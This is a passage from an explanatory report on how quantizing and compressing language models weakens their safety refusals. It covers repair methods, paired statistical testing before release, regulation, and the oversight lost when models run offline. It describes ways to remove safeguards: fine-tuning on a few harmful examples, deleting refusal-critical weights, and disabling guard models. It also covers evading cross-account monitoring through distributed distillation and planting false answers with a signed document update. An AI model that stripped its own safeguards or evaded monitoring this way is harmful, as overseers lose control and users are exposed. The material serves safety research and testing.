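Protecting fewer weights might work nearly as well. When only 20% of Llama's weights were kept at 16 bits, an average of 6.4 bits per weight, its rate on Do-Not-Answer was 4.8%, still below the original's 6.1%. But its score on a multiple-choice safety test fell by 2.7 points, and the Korean and Arabic tests covered only the 60% version. Al Hakim and colleagues also tried the method once with GPTQ, on Qwen2.5-7B, where it lowered the attack success rate on another set of harmful prompts from 15.0% to 13.7%.

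### Changing what the quantizer preserves

Quantization software is usually designed to keep each layer's output close to the original's, but developers can add a safety goal. *Q-realign* (2026) does this for models that have become less likely to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. While setting the rounding, it preserves the activations for harmless prompts and pushes those for harmful prompts away from them, so that the model can distinguish the two again. This takes up to 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) uses a safety objective to transform the model just before rounding, and reports better safety than competing methods when both weights and activations are quantized to 4 bits.

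### Quantization-aware training

At each step of quantization-aware training, the software rounds a copy of the weights, runs the model with that copy and measures the loss. It then updates the stored, unrounded weights as if no rounding had happened. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would otherwise block the update. With levels 0.1 apart, a stored weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.2. If training moves it past 0.25, it rounds to 0.3.

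This preserves the behaviour that the training data covers, which may not include refusal. *Q-resafe* tested two such methods with harmless conversations as training data. LLM-QAT updates all the weights, while QLoRA, as tested here, trains small matrices added to a rounded model. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | Original (%) | LLM-QAT, 8-bit (%) | LLM-QAT, 4-bit (%) | QLoRA, 8-bit (%) | QLoRA, 4-bit (%) |
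|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 15.1 | 16.9 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 9.2 | 18.4 | 20.7 | 37.1 | 39.4 |

Using 8 bits instead of 4 hardly helped, which suggests that most of the damage came from training on harmless text, as it did in some distilled students, rather than from rounding. Training the 16-bit models on the same conversations would test this, but the paper reports no such run. Training on ten harmful requests with harmful answers did much more damage, raising Llama's 4-bit rates to 71.2% with LLM-QAT and 85.3% with QLoRA.

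These results don't predict how a vendor's own build will behave, because a vendor can include its original safety data, as Meta did for its QLoRA build of Llama 3.2. Apple's before-and-after scores for its 2-bit phone model don't cover refusals, so outsiders can't tell from them whether the extra training preserved refusal.

### Repairing a finished build with Q-resafe

A developer can also take a build that has lost refusals and retrain it, using the original model as a guide. Chen and colleagues do this in four steps:

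1. They give the same prompts to the original model and the quantized build, and label the original's reply as preferred and the build's as rejected.
2. They score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, ignoring the sign, and select the top 60%.
3. They train a set of added matrices with direct preference optimization, allowing changes only to the selected weights, and repeat the selection every 1,000 steps.
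4. They round the changes to the build's own format and add them to its weights, so the file stays compressed.

The training minimizes

L = −log σ(β · [log(p_new(w) / p_old(w)) − log(p_new(l) / p_old(l))])

where w is the preferred reply, l is the rejected one, p_old and p_new are their probabilities before and after the repair, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose training makes the preferred reply 1.5 times as likely and the rejected reply a third as likely. The bracket is then log(1.5) − log(1/3), or about 1.5, and with β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20.

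The method always labels the original model's reply as better than the compressed build's. If the original refuses and the build complies, training on the pair teaches the build to refuse. If both refuse, the build learns only a difference in wording, and if both comply, it learns to comply as the original did. The method therefore works best when the original refuses reliably.

| 4- or 8-bit build | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
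|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 16.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, QLoRA, 4-bit | 42.3 | 2.4 |
| LLM.int8(), 8-bit | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 23.9 | 5.5 |
| FP4, 4-bit | 35.2 | 6.0 |

The model in the last three rows is probably also Llama-2-7B, though the paper doesn't name it. The repaired 4-bit version of Gemma-7B had an attack success rate of 10.1%, close to the original model's 9.2%.

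Much of the benefit comes from preference training itself. Ordinary preference optimization on all the weights of the QLoRA build also reached 2.4%, but it took 3.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.2. Selecting only the top 20% of weights cut the repair to half an hour but was less safe, leaving a rate of 13.9%. The repaired build scored 7.1 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.65 for the original, so general ability did not suffer. Again, nobody measured over-refusal.

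Chen and colleagues' headline figures for AWQ, 42.4% for the 4-bit build and 0.3% for the original, are not a fair comparison because they varied the sampling settings to find weaknesses only for the build. Under the same six settings, the original averaged 24.6% and the AWQ build 36.4%, so quantization added about 12 points. A simpler version of the repair, which keeps the selected weights at 16 bits and skips the training, brought the average back to 25.0%. It works much like Critical Weight Protection and uses the same amount of memory if it also keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits.

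Al Hakim and colleagues repeated this selection step, but not the training, on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. With 60% of weights protected, the attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer was 3.8% with the *Q-resafe* score, 4.3% with their own score and 6.0% with plain AWQ. On a second test, the rates were 8.3%, 7.3% and 9.0%, respectively. The two scores were about even on safety, although the researchers say theirs performs better.

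*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes a different repair for quantized models after fine-tuning, which projects the added matrices back onto directions associated with safe behaviour.

### When 8 bits is cheaper

An 8-bit build needs no safety data or retraining, and it is smaller than a 4-bit build with 60% of its weights protected. In tests by Al Hakim and colleagues, two 8-bit formats, FP8 and LLM.int8(), raised the share of unsafe replies by at most 1.4 points in any of the three models and three languages. Kadadekar's and Kaya's audits also found little change at 8 bits. By contrast, *Q-resafe* found 8-bit AWQ about 10 points worse than the original under varied sampling, but it tested older models.

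The quantization format still matters. SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, made almost all of Gemma-7B's replies unintelligible. On Do-Not-Answer, the automatic classifier labelled all of these unintelligible replies harmful, giving an attack success rate of 100%.

Many phones don't have enough memory for a 3-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, which needs about 3 GB, nearly twice as much as at 4.5 bits. A developer short of memory can first try Q6_K, Q5_K_M or Q4_K_M, which changed refusals little in Kadadekar's audit and require no extra training. The repairs are most useful when none of these builds fits, or when the one that fits has failed a refusal test.

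## How should a compressed model be tested before release?

The most useful way to test a compressed model is to give it and its original the same prompts and count how many labels change in each direction. A small team can afford this. Kaya's whole study of three phone-sized models took about 108 hours on one Apple M2 Pro computer with 16 GB of memory. For 7-billion-parameter models, Kadadekar rented a graphics card at $0.77 an hour.

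### A test for a small team

1. Fix the exact build and set-up that users will get. Record the file's hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file does), the program that runs it, the chat template and the sampling settings.
2. Collect several hundred harmful prompts and a similar number of harmless ones. Decide in advance how large a change in refusals would block the release.
3. Run the original, the build and an 8-bit build in the same program, with the same template and settings. Then restart the program and run the original and the build again.
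4. Have a judge model label every reply, and have people check a sample without knowing which version wrote which reply.
5. Compare the labels prompt by prompt.

Small differences in set-up can spoil the comparison. For example, Llama's chat template inserts the current date, so the model would receive different text on different days. Kaya fixed the date to prevent this. If the phone can't hold the 16-bit original, the team can compare the versions on a computer and then repeat some prompts on the phone.

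A team that uses one set of prompts to choose a build needs new prompts for the final test, because differences between builds tend to look larger in early results. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts 14.5 percentage points less often than the original did, and with 400 new ones 10.3 points less often.

### The paired comparison

The 400 new prompts divide up as follows:

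| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

The 333 prompts on which the two versions agreed cancel out, so the change in compliance is (13 − 54) / 400 = −10.25 points. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, shows whether chance could explain a split of 54 to 13. If compression had no net effect, each of the 67 changed labels would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least this uneven would then occur about once in two million tries (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁷). A quick approximation is

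(b − c)² / (b + c) = (54 − 13)² / 67 = 25.1

where b and c are the two counts of changed labels. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, warn against the common mistake of treating the two versions' scores as independent samples. Here that would raise the standard error of the 10.25-point drop from the correct 2.0 points to 3.4, which could make a smaller drop look like noise. Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided test, which looks only for deterioration. For refusals a two-sided test is better, because this build refused more and a one-sided test for lost refusals would not have flagged it.

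Their formula for the test's sensitivity also gives a rough number of prompts. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real change,

N ≈ p · (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where p is the share of labels that change and δ is the smallest net change worth detecting. If 17% of labels change, as they did here, a team needs about 130 prompts to detect a 10-point change, 530 for 5 points and 3,300 for 2 points.

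A test that finds no significant change doesn't show that the build is unchanged, because the test may have been too small to detect a change. Kaya called a build equivalent to its original only if the whole 90% interval for the change lay within 5 points of zero.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose labels are unlikely to change. This is risky for refusals, because a badly damaged build would stop refusing some of the plain harmful requests that the original always refuses, and those requests seem like the obvious ones to drop.

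### Why changed labels alone say little

The share of prompts whose label changes between two versions is called churn, and it can be high when the refusal rate hasn't moved. Kaya measured it in the forced-start test of 562 harmful requests:

| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, labels changed (%) | Qwen2.5-3B, net change (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, labels changed (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
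| 8-bit | 9.6 | +0.7 | 10.1 | −1.2 |
| 4-bit | 18.0 | +6.2 | 18.5 | 0.0 |

At 4 bits, 101 labels changed for Qwen2.5-3B and 104 for Llama. Of Qwen's changes, 68 were towards harmful replies and 33 were away from them, while Llama had 52 in each direction. Counting only the changed labels would have made the two compressed models look about equally affected.

The 8-bit rows show why the extra build is useful. Rounding to 8 bits hardly affected how well the models predicted text, but it changed about a tenth of the labels. Many replies had such small margins that a tiny disturbance flipped their labels.

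Sampling has a similar effect. When Kaya ran the original models twice at a temperature of 0.7, the two runs disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama. If an app samples its replies, the team should generate several per prompt and compare each prompt's compliance rate between versions, because McNemar's test takes only one label per prompt from each version.

A compressed model can refuse as many requests as the original and still be less safe. For example, it could start refusing 50 mild requests and answering 50 dangerous ones that the original refused. Testers should read the harmful requests that only the compressed model answered.

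### What engines and restarts add

Labels can also change for reasons unrelated to compression. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different programs add numbers in different orders. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured this effect in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They used two of Cloudflare's decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers, and counted how many of 2,400 answers changed.

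| What changed | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, 16-bit | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Low-level calculation routine | 10 | 14 |
| Quantization to Q8_0 | 21 | 25 |
| Quantization to FP8 | 51 | 39 |
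| Quantization to Q4_K_M | 139 | 84 |
| Quantization to NVFP4 | 139 | 136 |

Every 4-bit build changed far more answers than any restart or change of software did. The 8-bit builds were closer to this noise level, but Q8_0 still changed 21 and 25 answers in llama.cpp, where a restart changed none. An 8-bit build can therefore serve as a reference for a small disturbance, but the repeat runs in step 3 are still needed to measure noise alone.

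One repeat may not be enough. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger model's NVFP4 build a third time, its answers differed from the second run's on only 4 questions but from the first run's on 22. The effects of compression and of changing the engine also don't simply add up. The smaller model's FP8 build differed from the original on 51 answers in the same engine, but on 47 when the engine changed too.

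These counts come from one device and from models that only pick an option. A chat model writes hundreds of tokens, and one different token can change the rest of the reply. Other tests have found much larger effects. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a study in which changing the engine moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points, and Chimeraforge found large gaps in refusals between Ollama and vLLM, possibly because their chat templates differed.

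Kaya avoided that problem by sending exactly the same tokens to two programs. The 16-bit models' compliance rates differed by 2.5 and 0.8 points, and neither difference was significant.

### Judge errors and cut-off replies

Judge errors can shrink a real change or create a false one. If a judge flags only half of the harmful replies from both the original and compressed models, and never mislabels a harmless one, a true increase of 10 percentage points in the rate of harmful replies will appear as 5. If compression changes how the model writes, the judge may also make different errors on the two models, and the measured change could be wrong in either direction.

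In Kaya's forced-start test, the judge and the human labeller agreed on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies for the three models. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge mostly erred by missing harmful replies. Adding a second judge model helps less than it seems to, because two models can make the same mistakes. Kadadekar's two judges agreed on 91.1% of replies to plain harmful requests and 86.1% of replies to jailbreaks, but no person checked either judge.

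Cut-off replies caused much of the disagreement between Kaya and the judge. Kaya stopped each reply at 128 tokens, and 85% of the replies from Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build reached that limit. Kaya and the judge disagreed on 27.9% of the cut-off replies and 12.9% of the complete ones. Tripling the limit for 150 prompts left Llama's drop at 10.7 points and raised Qwen2.5-3B's increase from 4.0 to 6.0 points, so the limit did not cause either change. A team should still test with the app's own limit, or one long enough for most replies to finish.

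People usually can't label every pair, but they can label all the pairs where the judge gave the two replies different verdicts, plus a random sample of the rest, as Kaya did. The random sample is needed because the judge may have missed harm in one of the replies. Kaya's sample was too small for a precise estimate. Labelling 100 pairs from the largest group instead of 25 would have roughly halved the uncertainty from that group. More than one labeller would also help.

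### Which prompts to include

The harmful prompts should include both plain requests and jailbreaks, because a build's responses can change on one and not the other. The harmless prompts should likewise include both ordinary questions and requests worded like jailbreaks. The table shows how often Kaya's models refused each kind of harmless prompt.

| Model | Ordinary, original (%) | Ordinary, 4-bit (%) | Jailbreak-style, original (%) | Jailbreak-style, 4-bit (%) |
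|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 19.6 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.2 | 16.8 | 9.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 12.4 |

A team that tested with only ordinary questions would have missed the changes in Llama and Qwen3-4B. Kaya did not plan the jailbreak-style comparison in advance or correct it for multiple tests, so the result for Llama in particular needs repeating.

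Some prompts should ask for long, open-ended answers, since a model can pass refusal and multiple-choice tests and still endorse stereotypes when it writes an article. Longer replies also expose malfunctions. In a test with 200 harmless prompts, Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to stop and wrote the user's next message itself in 10.5% of replies, while the original model never did.

The test should cover every language the app supports. Ferrara reports stereotypes in all eight languages tested and warns that English-only tests would miss most of the problem. In languages the model handles poorly, testers should label unintelligible replies as a separate category, as Al Hakim and colleagues did.

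### Kadadekar's refusal-wording screen

Kadadekar proposes a quicker check that looks for changes in how a model words its refusals. The Refusal Template Stability Index compares four features of the build's refusals with the original's:

- the share that start with the most common opening
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings
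- their average length

The risk score adds up the changes after compression, giving more weight to those that were closely related to lost refusals in Kadadekar's audit. A score below 0.10 indicates low risk, and any build with a higher score needs a full safety test. Llama-3.2-1B's GPTQ build scored 0.43. After compression, its most common opening appeared 33.5 percentage points less often, and its refusals were 68 tokens longer on average.

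The index flagged 22 of the 45 compressed builds, including all ten that Kadadekar had classed as dangerous or nearly so. But Kadadekar had used the same 45 builds to set the weights and the cutoff. A leave-one-out check, which scored each build using weights calculated from the other 44, also flagged all ten. That check still used the same four features and cutoff, though, and it calculated the weights partly from other builds of the same model. Even without these limitations, ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

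The result may also be partly circular. Kadadekar identified the ten builds by keyword counts, which fall when a model rewords its refusals, and the index measures that same rewording.

Kadadekar looked for outside data to test the index on but found no public dataset with the full refusals of several compressed versions of one model. He advises recalibrating the index for each new set-up and does not treat a low score as proof of safety. The index saves little in any case, because the team must already have generated replies to harmful prompts to calculate the score.

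### Does the law require a test of the shipped build?

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 explicitly requires developers to test a model at the precision they ship. The EU law requires providers to evaluate a model, including with adversarial tests, only if it is a general-purpose model with systemic risk. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose that risk. Providers of other general-purpose models must document their testing and its results, unless they release the model under a qualifying open-source licence.

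The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a compressed build made by the original provider as the same model at a later stage of its life. A systemic-risk provider's duties therefore continue after it quantizes or distils the model. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which accompanies the law, is a little more specific. Under the code, risk assessment should consider the surrounding software and the computing resources available when the model runs, as far as a provider can foresee them. That is a good argument for testing the compressed build, but the code does not explicitly require it.

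Third parties who compress someone else's model will almost never take on these duties. Under the guidelines, they become the provider of a modified model only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested sign of such a change is using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification. Plain rounding uses no training compute. Kaya's AWQ builds used about 65,000 tokens of sample text, while Meta trained Llama 3.2 on up to 9 trillion. A build that had lost most of its refusals might present a significantly different risk, but it would not meet the compute criterion.

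The original provider remains responsible for its own model, but its duties for other people's builds are less clear. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications. That implies the provider should foresee the effects of some smaller ones, and quantization is an obvious candidate. The guidelines don't spell this out, and they are not binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. A company that puts a third party's build into a product may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system.

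California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a 4-bit copy counts. Someone who only compresses another company's model has not trained a frontier model, so they fall outside the law. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 also left out the annual third-party audits in an earlier California bill. Those audits might have exposed a gap between the tested model and the shipped one.

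Ferrara suggests amending such laws to require developers to report, with every evaluation, the precision and configuration of the build they tested. A regulator or customer could then see whether the results apply to the file on the device.

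## What oversight is lost when a model runs offline?

A company that hosts a model can see how people use it, suspend those who misuse it, and change the model itself. Offline deployment weakens these powers to different degrees. A phone maker that has promised privacy may see none of its model's output but still be able to replace the model. The owner of an air-gapped network may log every prompt but wait months for a fix. A developer loses the most when someone else holds the weights, because the holder can also remove the model's trained refusals.

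### What each function depends on

A provider needs live traffic to screen requests and replies. It must also know who sent the requests before it can suspend a user or notice that several accounts are linked. It needs control of the weights to patch or withdraw a model. The table shows what a developer can still do with its own model in each of the three connection states.

| Function | What it needs | Device that connects intermittently | Phone with a privacy promise | Air-gapped network |
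|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen requests and replies | Live traffic | Only through software on the device | Only through software on the device | No, but the owner can |
| Spot patterns across users | Traffic and identity | Yes, once logs arrive | No | No, but the owner can among its own users |
| Suspend a user | Identity and control of access | Yes, at the next connection | Yes, but it seldom learns of a reason to | No, but the owner can |
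| Learn of incidents | Logs or reports | Yes, once logs arrive | Only if users report them | Only if the owner shares them |
| Patch or roll back | Control of the weights | Yes, at the next connection | Yes, as phones update | Only if the owner installs the new file |
| Withdraw the model | Control of the weights | Yes, at the next connection | Yes, as phones update | Only if the owner agrees |

Delay harms some oversight functions more than others. If a field robot uploads its logs after four days, the developer can still find a pattern in them. By then it is too late to stop a harmful reply, so live screening has to happen on the device.

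If people can download the weights, as with Llama, the developer loses all six functions, even over copies on devices that are online all day. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe this loss in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The usual controls for moderately risky models are identity checks, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs. All of them require users to reach the model through the developer. A provider that hosts the model can also watermark its output so that others can trace it, but someone running a local copy can leave the watermark out.

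In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty methods for monitoring a model in use, verifying what it is doing or enforcing rules on it. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. But Ansari assumed in those ratings that whoever runs the model cooperates and that its users have low to medium capability. Ansari found no method adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and treated local use as a gap in coverage.

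Air-gapped networks pose a particular problem for monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, drew on three workshops with government and outside experts. One participant asked how to monitor a model in a secure, air-gapped environment. The report lists this question among the barriers to monitoring, since it was meant to document problems and not to solve them.

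### What only a view across accounts reveals

Some misuse looks harmless in any single conversation. For example, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had distilled Claude without authorization, using 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a heavy user could plausibly produce.

The individual requests also looked ordinary. In an example Anthropic gives, similar to prompts it saw repeatedly, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data. Nothing in that prompt would give a classifier grounds to block it. The requests were suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent their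 requests in synchronized bursts.

Anthropic used network addresses and request metadata to trace the accounts, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic detected the largest campaign, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

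If 24,000 people each ran a local copy of a model and sent it 670 similar requests, a filter on each device would check only its own user's requests, and nobody could compare requests across devices. Nobody would need to collect training text this way with downloaded weights, because anyone who has them can generate unlimited text without an account. But an influence campaign or a fraud could be spread over many devices in the same way. The owner of an air-gapped network can compare requests from its own users, but not from people on other networks.

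### Failures that nobody reports

Logs can also reveal failures too rare to show up in a test. Suppose a compressed build gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary request in 100,000. A pre-release test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a failure. A hosted service that answers a million requests a day would produce about ten, and classifiers or complaints might alert the provider to some of them. If the same requests were spread across a million private phones, the ten failures could happen every day without anyone connecting them.

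If a provider quantized its hosted model and the refusal rate fell, it could notice the change in its traffic and switch back the same day. The maker of an offline phone build may never find out about such a drop, so testing before release is more important for an offline build than for a hosted one.

*Aletheia* is a research prototype that helps clinicians in poorly resourced health facilities diagnose patients. According to *Aletheia* (2026), the software uses a 1.93 GB GGUF model and opens no outgoing network connection after installation. The system does not handle updates, rollback or usage reports. Its developers reason that a clinic without dependable internet can't rely on a mechanism that needs it, and that collecting data from a clinical tool raises its own governance questions. If the model kept missing the same diagnosis, the developers would find out only if a clinician noticed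 and told them.

Even when a deployer keeps logs, the developer may not see them. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index by Bommasani and colleagues, who found that developers do not know how their models are used unless a deployer or customer tells them. Some deployers can't legally share activity logs without consent, because the logs may contain personal data.

Developers can still learn about misuse indirectly. Tse and colleagues suggest looking at how people abuse similar hosted models, checking modified versions that people publish, and sharing warnings between companies. These methods can reveal a kind of misuse, but not who is doing it or how often.

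### How long a fix takes to arrive

Suppose a developer discovers a prompt that reliably gets dangerous instructions out of its model. If the developer hosts the model, it can protect every user at once by updating its servers. It may not need to change the weights, because it can add a classifier or put a new instruction in the system prompt. When the model runs offline on users' devices, each device has to download the fix.

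As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of the phones that are still unpatched update each day. The share still exposed after t days is

exposed = 0.95ᵗ

After 30 days this is 0.95³⁰, about 21%, or roughly 210,000 phones in a fleet of a million. The table compares this fleet with one in which a tenth of the phones never update, and with an air-gapped network that installs updates every three months and has just missed one.

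| Days after the fix | Phones, all update eventually (% exposed) | Phones, one in ten never updates (% exposed) | Network updated quarterly, worst case (% exposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 14 | 49 | 54 | 100 |
| 30 | 21 | 29 | 100 |
| 60 | 5 | 14 | 100 |
| 92 | 1 | 11 | 0 |

A phone in the first fleet goes without a fix for 20 days on average. If fixes appear at random times, the network that updates quarterly goes without one for about 45 days on average and three months at worst, but then the whole network gets the fix at once. A long delay is also less dangerous if only a few vetted employees can send the model prompts.

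Updating models on users' devices is difficult in practice. Reddi points out that users may not welcome frequent large downloads. Replacing the weights of Meta's smaller phone build of Llama 3.2 3B would mean downloading about 2.4 GB. Reddi also notes that a fleet of devices may run several versions of a model at the same time. If each phone has adapted its model to its user, a new version could overwrite those changes. A device can roll back a faulty update only if it has kept the old file or can fetch it.

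Compression adds a step to correcting a model, because after retraining the original, the developer has to quantize it again and test the new build, whose rounding errors will differ from the old one's. If the model is open, builds that other people have made from it stay uncorrected until each maker repeats the conversion and each user downloads the result. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a host can give every user a fix, while the developer of an open model can't guarantee that anyone adopts it.

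### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that controls the software on a device could remove a dangerous model at the next update, but it can't do this for weights it has published. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that attackers could fine-tune the released models for harm and that OpenAI could not then revoke their access. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that nobody can roll back all existing copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops many casual users from getting it, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else saved or uploaded again.

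Copies of a model also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the misuse of open models as "a shared international interest."

Because publishing a model's weights is permanent, some developers try to learn what they can while they still host the model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes giving a limited group monitored access first, then widening access, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. The company also suggests letting users fine-tune a model on the provider's servers, so that they can adapt it to their own data while the provider can still watch for misuse and cut off access.

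Z.AI followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI. The company first had selected security partners test the model, then gave other users access through its servers, and released the weights last. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but monitoring still ends for every downloaded copy.

### Ordinary users, careless integrators and hostile owners

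Ordinary users type requests into an app that someone else built. Some will ask for something dangerous out of curiosity, anger or distress, and a refusal may be enough to stop them. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, though some may try a published jailbreak. Lost refusals matter a great deal for this group because a damaged model will answer people who would have accepted a refusal.

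A careless integrator, who puts a model into a product without meaning any harm, might choose a build by its file size, leave out the recommended guard model or use the wrong chat template. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations can also weaken refusals, as the experiments with quantization-aware training and distillation showed. A hosted provider might notice that a customer's app was producing harmful replies and warn the customer. Offline, the integrator has to find the problem alone. A local filter helps, and Tse and colleagues recommend guard models to prevent accidental misuse and give integrators something to build on.

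An owner who wants harmful output and controls the weights can switch off a guard model and undo safety training with a small number of harmful examples. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that the safety-trained model can be made to write those examples itself. The owner could also delete the few weights that matter most for refusal, as Wei and colleagues did. A build that kept every refusal is therefore hardly safer against this owner than one that lost most of them.

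A refusal test can't measure the risk from hostile owners, who can remove the refusals, so developers test what the model could do without them. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and found that it did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. Thinking Machines trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found them no more useful for such work than other open models.

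Comparing each new release with other open models can let the total risk grow, because a model can pass while being slightly more dangerous than the last one, and these small increases add up. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem for any test based on added risk. OpenAI's fixed threshold avoids it if the threshold is set at the right level.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects against hostile owners better than refusals do, because fine-tuning can't restore knowledge the model never had. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. However, an owner can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

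Compression can help a hostile owner even if the model still refuses harmful requests. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models mainly increase the risk from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes expensive hardware. Ansari notes that compression makes capabilities that once needed a data centre available on consumer machines, where fewer controls apply.

One skilled person can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result. An ordinary user can then download and run it without any technical work.

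### What users gain by disconnecting

The lack of monitoring that hides misuse also protects privacy. *lm-Meter* (2025) lists the main advantages of running a model on the device: the data stays there, attackers have fewer ways in, and the model works without a connection. A doctor can use an on-device model without sending a patient's records to another company.

*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) argues that processing information locally does not determine whether its use is justified. An app could run entirely on a phone and still keep a record of conversations that its user expected it to delete.

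A local model also keeps working if the network fails or the provider closes. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) gives ships, remote infrastructure and disaster response as examples of settings where cloud services can't be relied on. A provider also can't lock someone out of a downloaded model by mistake. Some of the users whose bans Anthropic reversed on appeal may have lost access to a tool they needed for work.

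Isolation makes remote attack harder but leaves other routes open. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis explain that as a system becomes less connected, the main threat shifts from data theft over the network to tampered updates, removable drives and insiders. They tested this on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, with a model and a set of reference documents but no network connection. They then installed a document update that was validly signed but contained false information. The model had answered 30 test questions correctly before the update and got all of them wrong afterward. In 14 cases it gave the false answer the researchers had planted.

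Comparisons of offline and hosted models should also allow for the limits of hosted monitoring. When Anthropic banned one of the fraudulent accounts, the service that resold access replaced it with another. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid the copying among unrelated customers' requests. Classifiers can fail against attacks designed to defeat them. Tse and colleagues point out that users can sometimes remove a hosted model's safeguards through the provider's fine-tuning service.

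Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that they did not always know which AI systems their staff were using, particularly on personal devices. An employee with an approved tool may still use a private account to send some questions to a different service, whose provider can see the conversation even though the employer can't.

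## How do organisations supervise offline models in practice?

Supervision of offline models depends more on who owns the hardware than on whether it has an internet connection. A phone maker that has promised privacy relies largely on its users to report problems. The owner of an isolated government network can record every exchange, but governments have published little about whether anyone reads the records. The US military has detailed written rules, but only for weapons. Many people who run open models on their own machines have no supervision.

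| Setting | Who sees the replies | Who can change the model | How a failure comes to light | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone's built-in model | The user | The phone maker | The user chooses to report it | The maker ships a new version |
| Isolated government network | The user, and the owner if it keeps logs | The owner, using files from a supplier | Local logs or staff reports, under mostly unpublished procedures | The owner can switch the model off at once, but has to import and approve a repaired one |
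| Weapon system | Operators, and testers who collect data | The armed service and its contractors | Monitoring after the weapon enters use | Operators deactivate it, and engineers reprogram and retest it |
| Self-hosted open model | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Often it doesn't | The owner can delete that copy, but nobody can withdraw the rest |

### Phones

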